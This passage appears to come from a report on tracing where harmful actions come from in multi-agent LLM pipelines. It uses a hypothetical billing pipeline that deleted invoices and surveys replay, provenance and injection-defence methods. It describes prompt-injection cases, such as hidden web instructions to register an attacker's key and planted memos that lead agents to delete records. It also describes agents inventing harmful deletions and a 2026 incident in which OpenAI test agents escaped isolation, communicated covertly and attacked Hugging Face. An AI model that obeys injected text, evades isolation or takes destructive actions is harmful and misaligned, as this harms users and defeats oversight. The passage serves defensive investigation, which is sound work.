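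An investigator can save most of this by stopping the re-run early. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), which concerns how agents manage the text they work from, describes full re-runs as costly and hard to interpret, since later steps may diverge for unrelated reasons. Its method keeps everything before one decision the same, changes only the text the model sees, and examines that decision alone. This would be enough to test the shared notes, because a proposal to delete invoices would be visible in the plan. It would not show whether the reviewer would have stopped the plan or added a deletion of its own.

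### Getting back to the same point

A replay is informative only if it starts from the situation the agent was in. Running the task again does not guarantee this, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model always choose its most probable next word. Shah explains that companies process many customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch slightly changes the rounding in the calculations. Some recent models also don't let users set the temperature. A model on the investigator's own machine, handling one request at a time with a fixed random seed, produced identical outputs.

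In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 536 failed runs from three multi-agent frameworks, all using the same DeepSeek model at temperature 0, and measured how often the failures recurred. When they restarted the task from the beginning, the same failure recurred 68% of the time. Their system, SymTrace, also restarts the pipeline, but it answers each request with the recorded reply until it reaches the step where the failure began. SymTrace stops if a request differs from the record. With the earlier steps fixed this way, the same failure recurred 81% of the time.

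The improvement was modest partly because 71% of the cases had only two or three steps to fix. In cases with at least nine steps to fix, the advantage over a full restart rose to about 26 percentage points. Some of the remaining variation came from outside the pipeline. In one case, Wikipedia's server answered the original request but refused the replayed one because it had received too many requests.

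Luan and colleagues also restarted 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 new runs failed. With outcomes this unstable, a harm that disappears after an investigator changes a step may have disappeared by chance.

A snapshot of the whole environment can also be incomplete, which is a less obvious failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp took snapshots at 24 points in a test environment whose tools fail at random, then continued from each using a fixed script in place of a model. Runs restored from the same snapshot always matched one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tools failed. Once the researchers saved that position too, every restored run matched the original.

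Comparing the copies with each other would never have exposed this fault, nor would checking the final score, which was the same every time. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want researchers to report how closely an unedited replay matches the original run. If the conclusion is about rates, as with the billing reviewer, the outcomes only need to be equally frequent. They found neither figure reported for any of the replay methods they reviewed. Shah's program is meant to report how often replayed actions match the recorded ones, but the paper gives no number.

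In the billing case, the invoices are gone. In their survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, Liu and Li (2026) point out that a text record cannot undo irreversible operations, or restore hidden state or outside services that have since changed. The department therefore needs a copy of the database from before the run. It must also keep the replay away from the live database, where each harmful re-run could delete more records.

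Shah's demonstrations use imitation tools that return prepared results. This works for a delete command, which only has to report success, but less well for a web search, because an agent that words its query differently in the re-run needs a result nobody recorded. Editing an agent's history creates another mismatch if the database already shows the damage. For example, an executor might read a harmless plan but find half the invoices missing, which would not have happened in the original pipeline.

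### Substituting a correct action

Resampling shows what the same model might have done instead. An investigator can also write a better action and test whether the run then succeeds. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) automated this with a language model that had the failed trace, any error messages and the correct solution to the task. Starting from the first step, this analyser wrote a small correction that did not reveal the solution, and the run continued from there. If the run still failed, the analyser moved on to the next step. The method attributed the failure to the first step whose correction made the run succeed.

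Re-running the pipeline with one step changed carries out the experiment described in the definition of the earliest decisive error, which the Who&When annotators only imagined. But an analyser that knows the right answer can make a failed run succeed by changing a step that contained no mistake. It might add "keep all disputed invoices" to the billing reader's summary, and the planner would then leave them alone. The billing reader would get the blame even though its original summary was correct.

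Luck can have the same effect, because the published procedure tries each correction only once. Suppose the analyser changes one unimportant word in the reader's summary. The planner and the reviewer decide again, and the new run avoids the deletion with probability 0.76. The procedure would therefore blame the reader about three times out of four. Twenty re-runs with the change and twenty without it would show that the change made no difference. The problem is smaller for tasks that agents nearly always fail, because a re-run rarely succeeds by chance.

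*AgenTracer* used these labels, together with planted faults, to train a small model that reads logs without re-running anything. Without the correct answers to the tasks, the model found the step at fault in 37.3% of the short Who&When logs and 20.7% of the long ones. *ExpGuard* (2026) similarly uses replay to protect agents from corrupted records of past tasks. It compares original and neutralised versions of a record in advance and trains a model to estimate the risk, so agents do not have to wait for a replay before each decision.

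### Counting what recurs in failed runs

*Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents FAMAS, a method that runs a failed task 20 more times from the start without changing any step. A language model converts the logs into lists of agents, actions and results, and groups actions that mean the same thing. FAMAS then looks for actions that keep appearing when the task fails. This adapts an old way of finding bugs, in which a line of code looks suspicious if the tests that use it tend to fail.

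The basic score of an action is

½ [ *F*/*N* + *F*/(*F* + *S*) ],

where *N* is the number of failed runs, *F* the number of failed runs that contain the action, and *S* the number of successful runs that contain it. FAMAS multiplies this by (1 + β)(1 + γ). Here β is the fraction of the agent's actions that are of this kind, and γ is the fraction of the agent's runs in which the action appears. Further terms adjust for actions repeated within one run.

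In the billing case, 20 re-runs would typically contain six proposals to delete, five of which the reviewer approves. Adding the original run gives 21 runs, six of them harmful. No agent acts twice in a run, so the terms for repetition make no difference.

| Action | Harmful runs with it | Harmless runs with it | Basic score | FAMAS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader summarises correctly | 6 | 15 | 0.64 | 2.57 |
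| Planner proposes the deletion | 6 | 1 | 0.93 | 1.65 |
| Reviewer approves the deletion | 6 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.65 |
| Executor deletes the invoices | 6 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.65 |

The basic score ranks the reviewer and the executor above the planner because an approved deletion always ends in harm, while a proposed one doesn't always. The full score ranks the reader highest, but only because it does the same thing every time. The extra weights make more sense in long runs, where an agent does many different things and a recurring action stands out.

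The published results fit this. FAMAS found the decisive step in 41.4% of the long Who&When logs but only 23.8% of the short ones. The figure for long logs is higher than any achieved by the log-reading methods described above. However, Chen and colleagues could not reproduce the reported performance of either FAMAS or AgenTracer, neither of which had released code they could run.

FAMAS took an average of 105 minutes per failure, with about 38 minutes for a short log and 248 for a long one. It did nearly as well with five re-runs as with 20, finding the right step in an average of 46 of the 184 logs compared with 54.

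### Testing suspicions from the log

Reading the log first means that only a few steps need testing. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with Magentic-One. One run often contains several attempts at the task, each with its own plan. For each attempt, a model reads the log, identifies a suspected mistake and rewrites the orchestrator's plan or instruction to avoid it. The system then resumes from that point three times. The researchers had to run the tasks in Who&When again because its published logs contain the agents' messages but not the saved state needed to resume.

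DoVer counts a suspicion as validated if at least two of the three re-runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents followed the new instruction but made little or no progress. In one refuted case, the model had blamed an agent for failing to find a file that the agent had already opened. On the Who&When tasks, the tests validated about 16% of the suspicions and refuted between 14% and 21%. Most of the rest were inconclusive, often because an agent could not do what the new instruction said. For example, one agent was told to jump to the bottom of a web page but had no tool for that, so it scrolled down one screen. On easier tasks, the tests validated 35% of the suspicions and refuted 24%.

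Two successes out of three is weak evidence if the run might have succeeded anyway. In the billing pipeline, a meaningless edit to the reader's summary would pass this test 85% of the time. Different edits could also fix the same run, so a successful edit shows where the failure could have been prevented, not necessarily where it began.

Chen and colleagues tested suspected steps with a shorter re-run. Their method takes up to three suspected steps from the log, together with what each agent should have produced. It edits the input to the suspected step to steer the agent away from the mistake, then checks only the next three steps. They chose this short window because longer runs add more random variation, and because many failures came from the design of the whole system, so even a good correction might not make the run succeed.

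Step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more runs out of 220. When the right answers to the tasks weren't provided, it rose from 26.1% to 27.6%. Agent accuracy rose by less than two points in either case. A test like this can only choose among the steps that the log reader already suspected. If a replay showed that the experts had labelled a run wrongly, the correction would be scored as a mistake.

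Choosing the right step matters more for repairs. Luan and colleagues made one repair attempt on each of their 536 failed runs. Intervening at the last step rescued 1.3% of the runs, and intervening at a random step rescued 3.7%. Intervening at a step that showed signs of trouble, with an instruction about the particular problem, rescued 20.1%. Only the interventions at troubled steps included tailored instructions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the instruction from that of the location. Still, the low rate for the last step is a reason not to start with the billing executor.

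### Putting another model in the same role

If the planner invented the deletion, the department will want to know whether to change the planner's instructions or its model. It can have a different model write the plan from the same instructions and inputs. If the new model proposes the deletion just as often, the cause is probably in the instructions or inputs. The department can also keep the model and rewrite the instructions.

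Shah's version of the swap replaces the model at the chosen step and every later one. All four billing agents share a model, so swapping it at the planner would also change the reviewer and the executor, and a drop in deletions might come from a stricter reviewer. To test the planner alone, the department should collect the new model's plans and pass them to the original reviewer.

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) reports experiments with GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in different roles. Most failures the pipelines could not recover from began with a flawed plan in the first step. Gemini made the fewest errors as planner and GPT-4o the most. Planning errors were also less common in well-defined tasks such as writing code. A department that tested only the effect of the model or only the effect of the task could therefore easily blame the wrong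 one.

Small samples can mislead here as well. Suppose the original model proposes the deletion in 6 of 20 re-runs and the replacement model proposes it in 1 of 20. If both models were equally likely to propose it, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 9% of the time.

A company may also have withdrawn the original model, as in the Hugging Face attack, so the investigator can test only a substitute. The original may have been prone to proposing the harmful plan even if the substitute never does. If the substitute does propose it, the instructions and inputs can at least produce such a plan without the original model.

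### Hiding the request or the document

Some defences against prompt injection re-run a step while the agent is working, to check whether an action came from the user or from something the agent read. The guard in *MELON* (2025) keeps the retrieved text but replaces the user's request with a neutral task that normally needs no tools. If the agent makes a similar tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the text, so the guard flags an attack.

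*AttriGuard* (2026) describes the reverse test. The guard keeps the user's task and the agent's past actions, but rewrites the retrieved text to weaken any commands in it. It allows a tool call only if the agent proposes much the same call again after reading the rewritten text. *CausalArmor* (2026) removes one piece of the input at a time and measures how much the model's choice depended on it. It runs its full defence only when untrusted text influenced the choice more than the user's request did.

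*AgentSentry* (2026) combines both changes in four re-runs, none of which carries out the proposed action. For an agent that sees both the staff's request and the documents, the re-runs would ideally give these results.

| Request | Document | Agent invented the deletion to meet the request | Document ordered it | Deletion needed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | Unchanged | Deletes | Deletes | Deletes |
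| Hidden | Unchanged | Does not | Deletes | Does not |
| Shown | Cleaned | Deletes | Does not | Does not |
| Hidden | Cleaned | Does not | Does not | Does not |

The last column shows why hiding only the request is not enough. An old memo that says "delete disputed entries before closing" may have no effect until the staff ask the agent to close the accounts. MELON's test would miss this case, while AttriGuard's would catch it. But AttriGuard's could also block a legitimate action if the staff had asked the agent to follow a document's instructions.

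The log-reading benchmarks could not supply this kind of evidence, which can identify a document as the source. The billing executor, however, sees only an approved plan, not the request or the document. A guard around the executor that treated the plan as the user's request would attribute the deletion to the user and let it through. The department would therefore have to run the test on the reader and the planner. Those agents make no harmful tool calls, so the test would have to compare their summaries and plans.

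### What a model tends to do and what it did

The planner's effect is 0.76, the share of re-runs in which the invoices survive. In 70% of re-runs the planner writes a harmless plan, and the invoices always survive. In the other 30% it proposes the deletion again, and the reviewer stops it a fifth of the time, so the total is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2. A planner that nearly always proposed the deletion would have a much smaller effect, although its proposal would matter just as much to the outcome.

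Research on the reasoning that models write before they answer offers a way to separate the two. *Thought Anchors* (2025) resamples one sentence of the reasoning at a time and counts only the replacements that differ in meaning from the original. For a sentence *S*, a replacement *T* and the model's final answer *A*, the importance of the sentence is

*D*<sub>KL</sub>[ *p*(*A*′ | *T* differs from *S*) ‖ *p*(*A*) ],

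which measures how far the distribution of answers shifts when the model writes something else. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more than those that recalled facts or did calculations.

For the billing planner, the equivalent is to count only the re-runs in which it does not propose the deletion. None of them ends in harm, so the harm depended entirely on the proposal. With a reviewer that tends to add the deletion itself, 90% of those re-runs would still end in harm.

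*Thought Branches* (2025) observes the same thing within a single model's reasoning. The content of a removed sentence often returns later, and the paper counts how many times the researcher must intervene to keep it out. A single removal can therefore make an idea look unimportant when the model would have come back to it anyway. The department could test its pipeline the same way, by removing the deletion step each time it reappears. If the department has to remove it from both the planner's output and the reviewer's, rewriting only the planner's instructions will not protect the invoices.

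Even many re-runs leave some doubt about whether the line in the shared notes caused the deletion in a single run. Suppose the planner proposes the deletion in 90% of re-runs with the line and 30% without it. The line makes deletion more likely, but some of the plans written with it would have included the deletion anyway. The line made the difference in at least 60% of all runs (90 minus 30) and at most 70% (the share with no deletion when the line is removed). Dividing these figures by 90%, the share of runs with the line that include the deletion, gives a probability of between 67% and 78% that the line was necessary for the deletion that actually happened. More re-runs would not narrow that range.

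A full trace shows who originated the plan, even if 20 re-runs never produce the deletion again. Getting no deletions in 20 re-runs would suggest only that the plan was unusual, probably occurring in fewer than 16% of runs.

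## Recording where each piece of text came from

Investigators can reconstruct a plan's source after the harm is done by reading logs or re-running steps. The billing department could also have its pipeline record sources as it runs. A provenance record is information attached to a piece of text or data that shows where it came from and what has happened to it since. If "delete disputed invoices" reached the executor with a reliable record attached, an investigator could look up whether the line began in a customer's email or with the planner.

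The simplest provenance record is a label. The software that passes documents to the reader could label one text "customer email" and another "staff request". A label gives the kind of source but not the route the text took, so larger systems use a graph. In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium published PROV, a general vocabulary for such graphs. It describes things such as documents, the activities that use and generate them, and whoever is responsible for each activity. In the billing run, the reader's turn used a memo and generated a summary, and the planner's turn used the summary and generated a plan. An investigator can follow these links back from the delete call to every document that could have contributed to it.

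A record that a model received a piece of text shows only that the text could have influenced its output. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes links that were logged, inferred or declared. Software can log that the planner received the summary and produced the plan. An investigator has to infer whether the plan depended on one sentence of the summary, for example by replaying the step. An agent can also declare what it relied on, but this is the weakest evidence. More detailed logging doesn't remove the need for inference, so for a system that has to face an audit, the survey recommends spending money on the ability to replay steps before finer logs.

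### Taint tracking, and why language models break it

For decades, programmers have automatically tracked where data comes from. In taint tracking, a tool marks data from an untrusted source as tainted, then marks every value the program computes from it. Suppose a customer types text into a web form and the program joins it to a database command. The command is now tainted, and the tool can stop the program before it runs the command. TaintDroid, a tracker from 2010, used this method to follow private data through Android phones.

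Information-flow control adds rules about where labelled data may go. Each piece of data has a level of trust (and often a level of secrecy too), and anything computed from several inputs takes the level of the least trusted one:

trust(*y*) = min { trust(*x*) : *x* is an input to *y* }.

If the staff's request has trust 1 and a customer's email has trust 0, text computed from both has trust 0. A rule might then allow only data with trust 1 to reach the delete tool.

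A language model computes its output from everything in its input. The billing reader opens customers' emails every month, so its summary always has trust 0, as do the plan, the approved plan and the executor's calls. Because of this over-labelling, the rule would block every deletion, including the ones the staff had asked for. The label is also useless for attribution, because it is the same whether an email supplied the plan or only mentioned a late parcel.

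The department could instead label only text that a model visibly copied, but then it would lose track of plans passed on in other ways. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) gives an example in which a web page contains an instruction for a research agent to include a confidential patient note in its report, rewritten in an analyst's language. The agent complies, and the report reveals the patient's details without copying any sentence from the note.

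Untrusted text can also influence a choice without any of its content reaching the tool call. In another of their examples, an email disguised as a policy update leads an agent to forward later messages to an attacker. The forwarded messages are ordinary customer correspondence and contain nothing from the policy email. Similarly, a planted memo could lead the billing planner to delete disputed invoices, and the executor's call would contain only invoice numbers from the department's own database.

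A tool can examine the "if" statement that determines which way an ordinary program goes, but a language model's choice happens inside its weights, where no such statement exists.

The record of a text's origin can also be lost over time. If an agent saves a customer's claim to the shared notes and the software doesn't store the source label with it, the claim will later look like the department's own knowledge.

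### Tracing the arguments of a tool call

One way to limit over-labelling is to track each argument of a tool call separately. An argument is a value the agent passes to the tool, such as an account number. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) records the sources of each argument and whether the agent copied, derived or generated it. Its graph has a node for the user's request and one for each tool call, with a link from every source to the call that used it. AgentSentry is a different system, which re-runs a step with the request or the document hidden.

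In the researchers' test data, users sometimes ask an agent to email someone named Lily, and in other runs an injection tells the agent to email her. A list of permitted addresses must either let the attack through or block the legitimate emails. The graph can distinguish the two cases because it records whether the address came from the user or from a document.

The graph also shows how many untrusted retrievals a value passed through. A retrieval is a tool call that fetches data, and it is untrusted if outsiders can write what it returns. If *s* is the set of sources of an argument, its untrusted depth is

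depth(*s*) = max { *d*(*c*) : *c* in *s* },

where *d*(*c*) = 0 if the source *c* is not an untrusted retrieval. If it is one, *d*(*c*) is 1 plus the greatest depth among *c*'s own arguments.

Suppose the billing reader searches the inbox with a term from the staff's request. It finds a customer's email that names a shared file and opens the file, which lists invoice numbers to delete. Those numbers pass through the summary and the plan into the executor's call.

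- The search term came from the staff, so its depth is 0.
- The file name came from the email, an untrusted retrieval whose argument had depth 0, so its depth is 1 + 0 = 1.
- The invoice numbers came from the file, an untrusted retrieval whose argument had depth 1, so their depth is 1 + 1 = 2.

Sequeira and Iqbal treat a depth of two or more as a sign of an injection laundered through several retrievals. If the reader had instead found half of the numbers in one email and half in another, with neither email leading to the other, the depth would be max(1, 1) = 1, because depth measures the length of the longest chain, regardless of how many untrusted sources there are.

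The three handoffs between the billing agents don't increase the depth, because the formula counts only retrievals. This works only if one graph covers the whole pipeline. If the executor kept its own graph, the approved plan would replace the user's request, and the invoice numbers would have depth 0.

The calculation also stops at the first source that is not an untrusted retrieval. If the reader had saved the list in the shared notes, and the department classed those notes as trusted, the depth would again be 0. The depth would also be 0 for the planted memo that persuaded the planner to delete "all disputed invoices", because the executor would take the numbers from the department's database. An argument's sources show where its value came from, but the decision to use that value may have come from somewhere else.

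Another weakness is that the agent itself reports the sources. Agent-Sentry adds instructions and extra fields for these reports, then removes the fields before the tool runs. It checks some of the answers by searching the untrusted texts for each value. This would catch an agent that copied an account number from an email and attributed it to the user, but it would miss a paraphrase because the search looks for exact wording.

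Agent-Sentry uses the graph to allow or block calls, and a language model judges any that its other checks leave undecided. On 5,380 runs that the researchers generated, the version with a trained classifier blocked 96.8% of attacks and allowed 96.4% of harmless runs.

In the paper's main result on existing benchmarks, its rules blocked 94.3% of attacks and allowed 95.1% of harmless runs, but the researchers had used those same runs to build the rules. On runs held back for testing, the rule-based version blocked 93.2% of attacks and allowed 87.1% of harmless runs, while the trained version blocked 91.2% and allowed only 69.1%. The benchmarks had few harmless runs to learn from. Their requests also tend to take the form "pay the bill in this file", so legitimate values come from untrusted documents, as injected ones do.

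### Following the meaning after the run

Cai and colleagues built NeuroTaint, which audits a finished run for the flows that checks for copied text miss. It keeps labels with any text an agent saves to memory and restores them when an agent reads that text again. A line that the billing reader copied from an email into the shared notes in March would still have the email's label in June.

When the run contains a sensitive tool call, NeuroTaint compares the call with each labelled source that could have reached it. The first comparison looks for a unique code that the software had appended to the source, which works only if the model copied the code along with the text. The second measures shared wording:

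overlap = |LCS(source, call)| / min(|source|, |call|),

where LCS is the longest sequence that appears in both texts in the same order, and an overlap of at least 0.15 normally counts as a flow. Take the memo's phrase "disputed entries should not be on file at closing" and the planner's "delete disputed invoices". Counted in words, they share one word out of the shorter text's three, an overlap of 0.33. But "keep disputed invoices" would score exactly the same. Shared wording can show that two texts are about the same thing without showing that one supplied the plan in the other.

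The third comparison converts each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. The fourth makes the same comparison with small parts of the source, because one harmful sentence barely changes the overall meaning of a long web page.

If all four find nothing, a language model reads the history with the suspect source replaced by a neutral placeholder and predicts whether the agent would still have made the call. This resembles the masked re-runs used against prompt injection, except that the agent is not run again.

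Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios they wrote themselves, half of which contained a flow from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool. They compared it with FIDES, an information-flow control system for agents.

| | Flows found, out of 200 | False alarms, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 187 | 16 |
| FIDES | 108 | 106 |

FIDES treats a path from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool as strong evidence of a flow, so it flagged more than half of the scenarios that had no flow. The comparison favours NeuroTaint because its designers built the scenarios around the kinds of flow it looks for, whereas FIDES is meant to prevent bad flows during a run. Still, the false alarms show that a path reveals little about what travelled along it.

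In seven of NeuroTaint's 13 misses, the content had been reworded several times. Repeated rewording can reduce the similarity to the source until it falls below the threshold. This is a particular concern for pipelines, where a plan may be summarized, turned into a list of actions and edited by a reviewer before it is carried out.

### Tracing an injection to its entry point

An attack may involve several tool calls that share no data. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to download software from a web page and upload it to a code repository. The page contains hidden instructions to register an attacker's access key and clear the agent's working memory. The agent does both jobs, alternating between them. The call that clears the memory has no arguments, so a graph of where each call's arguments came from can't connect it to the web page.

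AgentTracer (different from AgenTracer, the model trained on replays and planted faults) connects tool calls using reasoning records, the text an agent writes before it acts. For each decision, a language model extracts what the agent was responding to and what it meant to do. AgentTracer then matches the decision to a tool call that succeeded, so a plan the agent never carried out adds no link.

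Next, AgentTracer determines what the user's request authorized, including ordinary supporting steps such as finding a file before sending it. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, the file may supply the payee and the amount but can't add new tasks. AgentTracer marks each step whose action, target or conditions went beyond the request.

The investigator supplies the harmful call, and AgentTracer follows the marked steps back from it. If the trail begins at an outside resource, that resource is the source of the injection. Otherwise, AgentTracer doesn't attribute the harm to an injection, because the agent may have misunderstood the request or made a mistake. In the billing run, it should attribute the deletion to an injection if the instruction came from a planted document, but not if the planner invented it.

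Yao and colleagues tested AgentTracer on 600 logs of successful attacks, hidden among records of 1,800 ordinary requests and 9,000 ordinary tool calls. It found the exact line where the injection entered the log in 94.2% of the attacks. In a separate comparison on 100 attacks, it found the line in 94. The next best method found it in 76, and OpenAI's Codex agent, reading the logs directly, found it in 70. NeuroTaint detected 98 of the attacks but found the entry line in only 40. The researchers had to rebuild some competing methods from their published descriptions, which may have put those methods at a disadvantage.

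The method appears to depend heavily on the reasoning records. On another 100 attacks, Yao and colleagues replaced the graph with one that linked calls chronologically. The method's accuracy on the entry line fell from 91% to 74%, and the share of the attack's calls it recovered fell from 90% to 59%. They take this as a sign of how the method would perform on agents that keep no reasoning records. Even where such records exist, they may be incomplete or untrue.

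All 600 attack logs in the tests contained an injection, so the tests don't show how often AgentTracer would wrongly attribute an agent's own plan to a document. This is the main gap in the evidence for an investigator who doesn't yet know whether there was an injection.

The researchers examined 100 logs without injections, but only to see whether AgentTracer would mark legitimate steps as unauthorized. It wrongly marked 13 of 369. It also marked 25 steps where the agent had departed from the request without an injection. Those 25 steps are the closest the study comes to plans that an agent originated, and the researchers didn't trace them back.

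### Marks in the words themselves

Sometimes only the text survives, for example when a clerk pastes the billing plan into an email and the department deletes its logs a month later. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose Implicit Execution Tracing, a method that puts a hidden statistical mark into everything an agent writes.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving every possible next token a score. Each agent has a secret key that slightly raises some scores and lowers others, in a pattern that depends on the preceding token. No single word reveals the agent, but over a longer passage its choices fit its own pattern better than anyone else's. Someone who holds the keys can later compute, for each agent *a* and each position *t* in the text,

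*f*(*t*, *a*) = (1/*w*) Σ *x<sub>j</sub>*(*a*), summed over the *w* tokens from *t* onwards,

where *x<sub>j</sub>*(*a*) measures how well token *j* fits that agent's pattern. The agent with the highest average is the presumed author, and a change in the lead suggests a change of author.

The marks depend on the keys, so the method can distinguish agents that run on the same model, as the four billing agents do. But the department rents its model, so the AI company would have to apply the keys as the model writes.

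The researchers tested groups of four to six agents, connected in a chain, a star or a tree. The method assigned 94.2% to 95.7% of tokens to the right agent. Language models that read the same text without using the marks got 19% to 32% right. A simple classifier trained on each agent's first reply reached 80% to 84%, so the agents in these tests were already fairly easy to tell apart by their wording. Replacing names and email addresses with placeholders had little effect on the marks.

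The marks were less helpful for finding the agent responsible for a failure. On runs from Who&When, a small model that read the whole log identified the right agent 54% of the time. Accuracy fell to 5% when the researchers removed the agents' names, and rose to only 26% when they used the marks to restore the names.

The method also needs a fair amount of text. The researchers averaged over 64 tokens at a time, and the line "delete disputed invoices" has only a few, so the mark could identify who wrote the whole plan but hardly who wrote that one line. The method always attributes text to the best-fitting agent, even if the reader pasted that text into its summary from a human's memo.

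### Who wrote the words and who had the idea

Even a perfect mark would show only who chose the words. If the planner turned the memo's "should not be on file at closing" into "delete disputed invoices", the line would carry the planner's mark, just as if the planner had invented the deletion. If the reviewer then rewrote the line, its own mark would replace the planner's. Nian and colleagues did not test what happens when one agent rewords another's text, but these results follow from the method, because an agent that rewords text chooses the new words under its own key.

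A reviewer that copies the planner's text exactly leaves the planner's mark in place, because the score depends only on the words and their order. The table compares an ideal mark with an ideal record of sources.

| What happened | Whose mark is on the line | Where the record of sources leads |
|---|---|---|
| The planner invented the deletion | Planner | Planner, with no outside source |
| The planner reworded a memo | Planner | Memo |
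| The planner invented it and the reviewer copied it | Planner | Planner, with no outside source |
| The planner invented it and the reviewer reworded it | Reviewer | Planner, with no outside source |

The mark can't distinguish the cases in the first two rows, which an overseer most needs to tell apart. In the last row, it points to a relay.

To get from the writer to the source, an investigator has to find out what the writer drew on. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) does this using the model's attention weights, the numbers that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. It uses the strongest weights in each passage of the input to find the passage responsible for an output. On a set of questions with planted instructions, it had a precision and a recall of 0.95, compared with 0.80 for an earlier method, and took about 10 seconds per case instead of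 over 100. The method requires access to the model's internals. If the model is closed, an investigator has to use an open one instead, and the result shows what influenced the substitute rather than the original. AttnTrace also covers only one model's input at a time, so it would trace the billing executor's output back to the plan but no further.

Finding no outside source for a plan can be more informative than finding a mark. If the record of a run is complete and nothing from outside contained the plan, one of the agents originated it. A complete record includes the agents' standing instructions, tool descriptions and shared notes, as well as the documents. The model may have picked up the idea of deleting awkward records from its training data, but the plan still entered this pipeline at one of its agents.

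How strong this evidence is depends on how well the department can recognize a plan in different words. Suppose it starts out thinking that an outside source and an invention by an agent are equally likely. In its designers' tests, NeuroTaint missed 6.5% of flows and correctly reported nothing in 92% of the scenarios without one. If the same rates applied here, a report of no flow would reduce the probability of an outside source from 50% to

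0.065 / (0.065 + 0.92) = 6.6%.

FIDES missed 46% of flows and reported nothing in 47% of the scenarios without a flow. If FIDES reported nothing, that would barely change the probability that a flow had occurred, leaving it at 49%.

Gaps in the record weaken the conclusion further. If the log had a 10% chance of omitting the relevant document, NeuroTaint's chance of missing an outside source would rise to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.065, or about 16%. The probability of an outside source after a clean report would then be about 15%, more than twice the probability with a complete record.

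### Signed messages and agents' identities

A provenance record is useful only if it is genuine. Digital signatures guard against forged messages between agents. The sender uses a private key to compute a signature from the message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the key's holder signed exactly that message.

A signature shows who sent a message but, like a mark on the words, is not evidence of who had the idea. The reviewer signs the plan it approves, so if the planner proposes a deletion, the executor receives it with the reviewer's signature. An agent that has followed a prompt injection also produces valid signatures.

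Signatures become more useful for tracing when they cover an agent's inputs as well as its output. The software around each agent could compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes, and sign

(*a*, hash(*x<sub>t</sub>*), hash(*y<sub>t</sub>*)),

where *a* is the agent, *x<sub>t</sub>* its input and *y<sub>t</sub>* its output. An investigator could then confirm that the planner received the summary the reader had written, and that nobody had shortened it on the way. The surrounding software should hold the keys, because an agent that controls its own key could sign a false account of what it received. Signing doesn't always serve the overseer, either. The agents in the 2026 attack on Hugging Face devised a signing scheme of their own.

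Hashes can also protect the log. If each entry includes the hash of the one before,

*h<sub>t</sub>* = hash(*h*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, entry<sub>*t*</sub>),

then changing an early entry changes every later hash. Someone who controlled the entire log could recompute them all, so the department would need to deposit the latest hash with an outsider from time to time. None of this is new technology, but Wang and colleagues found no mention of signing or tamper evidence in the descriptions of the agent-tracing systems they reviewed. The reader of such a trace has to trust whoever stored it.

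All of these methods need each agent to have its own identity and key, which many agents lack, as Otsuka and colleagues reported. The identity should also show which instance was running and which version of the instructions it had, since the department may rewrite the planner's instructions between monthly runs.

Existing standards cover parts of this. PROV supplies a vocabulary for sources and derivations, and OpenTelemetry's draft covers the events of an agent's run. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, an internet standard from 2020, lets an access token name both the person whose authority is in use and the program acting for them. The token can also list earlier programs in a chain of delegation. The Agent2Agent protocol, which agents from different companies can use to communicate, lets an agent publish a signed description of itself. These standards can establish who was allowed to act and who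 acted. An overseer who wants to know where a plan came from still has to keep the inputs and compare their content.

### The costs of keeping such records

When labels are used to block actions, over-labelling can stop legitimate work. Sequeira and Iqbal also tested CaMeL, a system that strictly separates a trusted planner from untrusted data. It blocked 99.3% of attacks but allowed only 31.0% of harmless runs. A department that used labels only for investigation would avoid blocking legitimate work, but if every deletion in the past year had the label "influenced by customer email", the label would not help investigators trace the harmful one.

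Privacy is a reason to keep fewer records, but the department can recognize a reworded plan only if it keeps the text of its sources, which include customers' complaints and bank details. Storing only hashes would reveal much less, but hashes can only show that a memo is unchanged, because two texts with the same meaning have unrelated hashes. Deleting old sources limits the exposure, but it also removes the evidence of where an old line in the shared notes came from. Labels that persist in memory also reduce privacy, since they show which customer's message lay behind a decision months later.

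Wang and colleagues list storage, privacy exposure and added complexity among the drawbacks of detailed records, and suggest matching the level of detail to the risk. The billing department could keep the full inputs behind every call to the delete tool, under restricted access, and keep only hashes for steps that lead to no change in the database. The shared notes would need fuller records than most other text, because the department can't know in advance which line a later agent will act on.

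## The 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack involved about 700 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep completely apart, but they had found a way to exchange messages. In the billing pipeline, an investigator knows in advance which agent passes text to which, whereas an investigator looking for the originator of this attack has to search tens of thousands of messages.

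Two reports came out on 26 August. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI did not pay them, but it could remove non-public information from their report. OpenAI published the other report, *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which drew partly on the outside investigators' work. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between independent reports would be.

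### Impossible tasks and a message board

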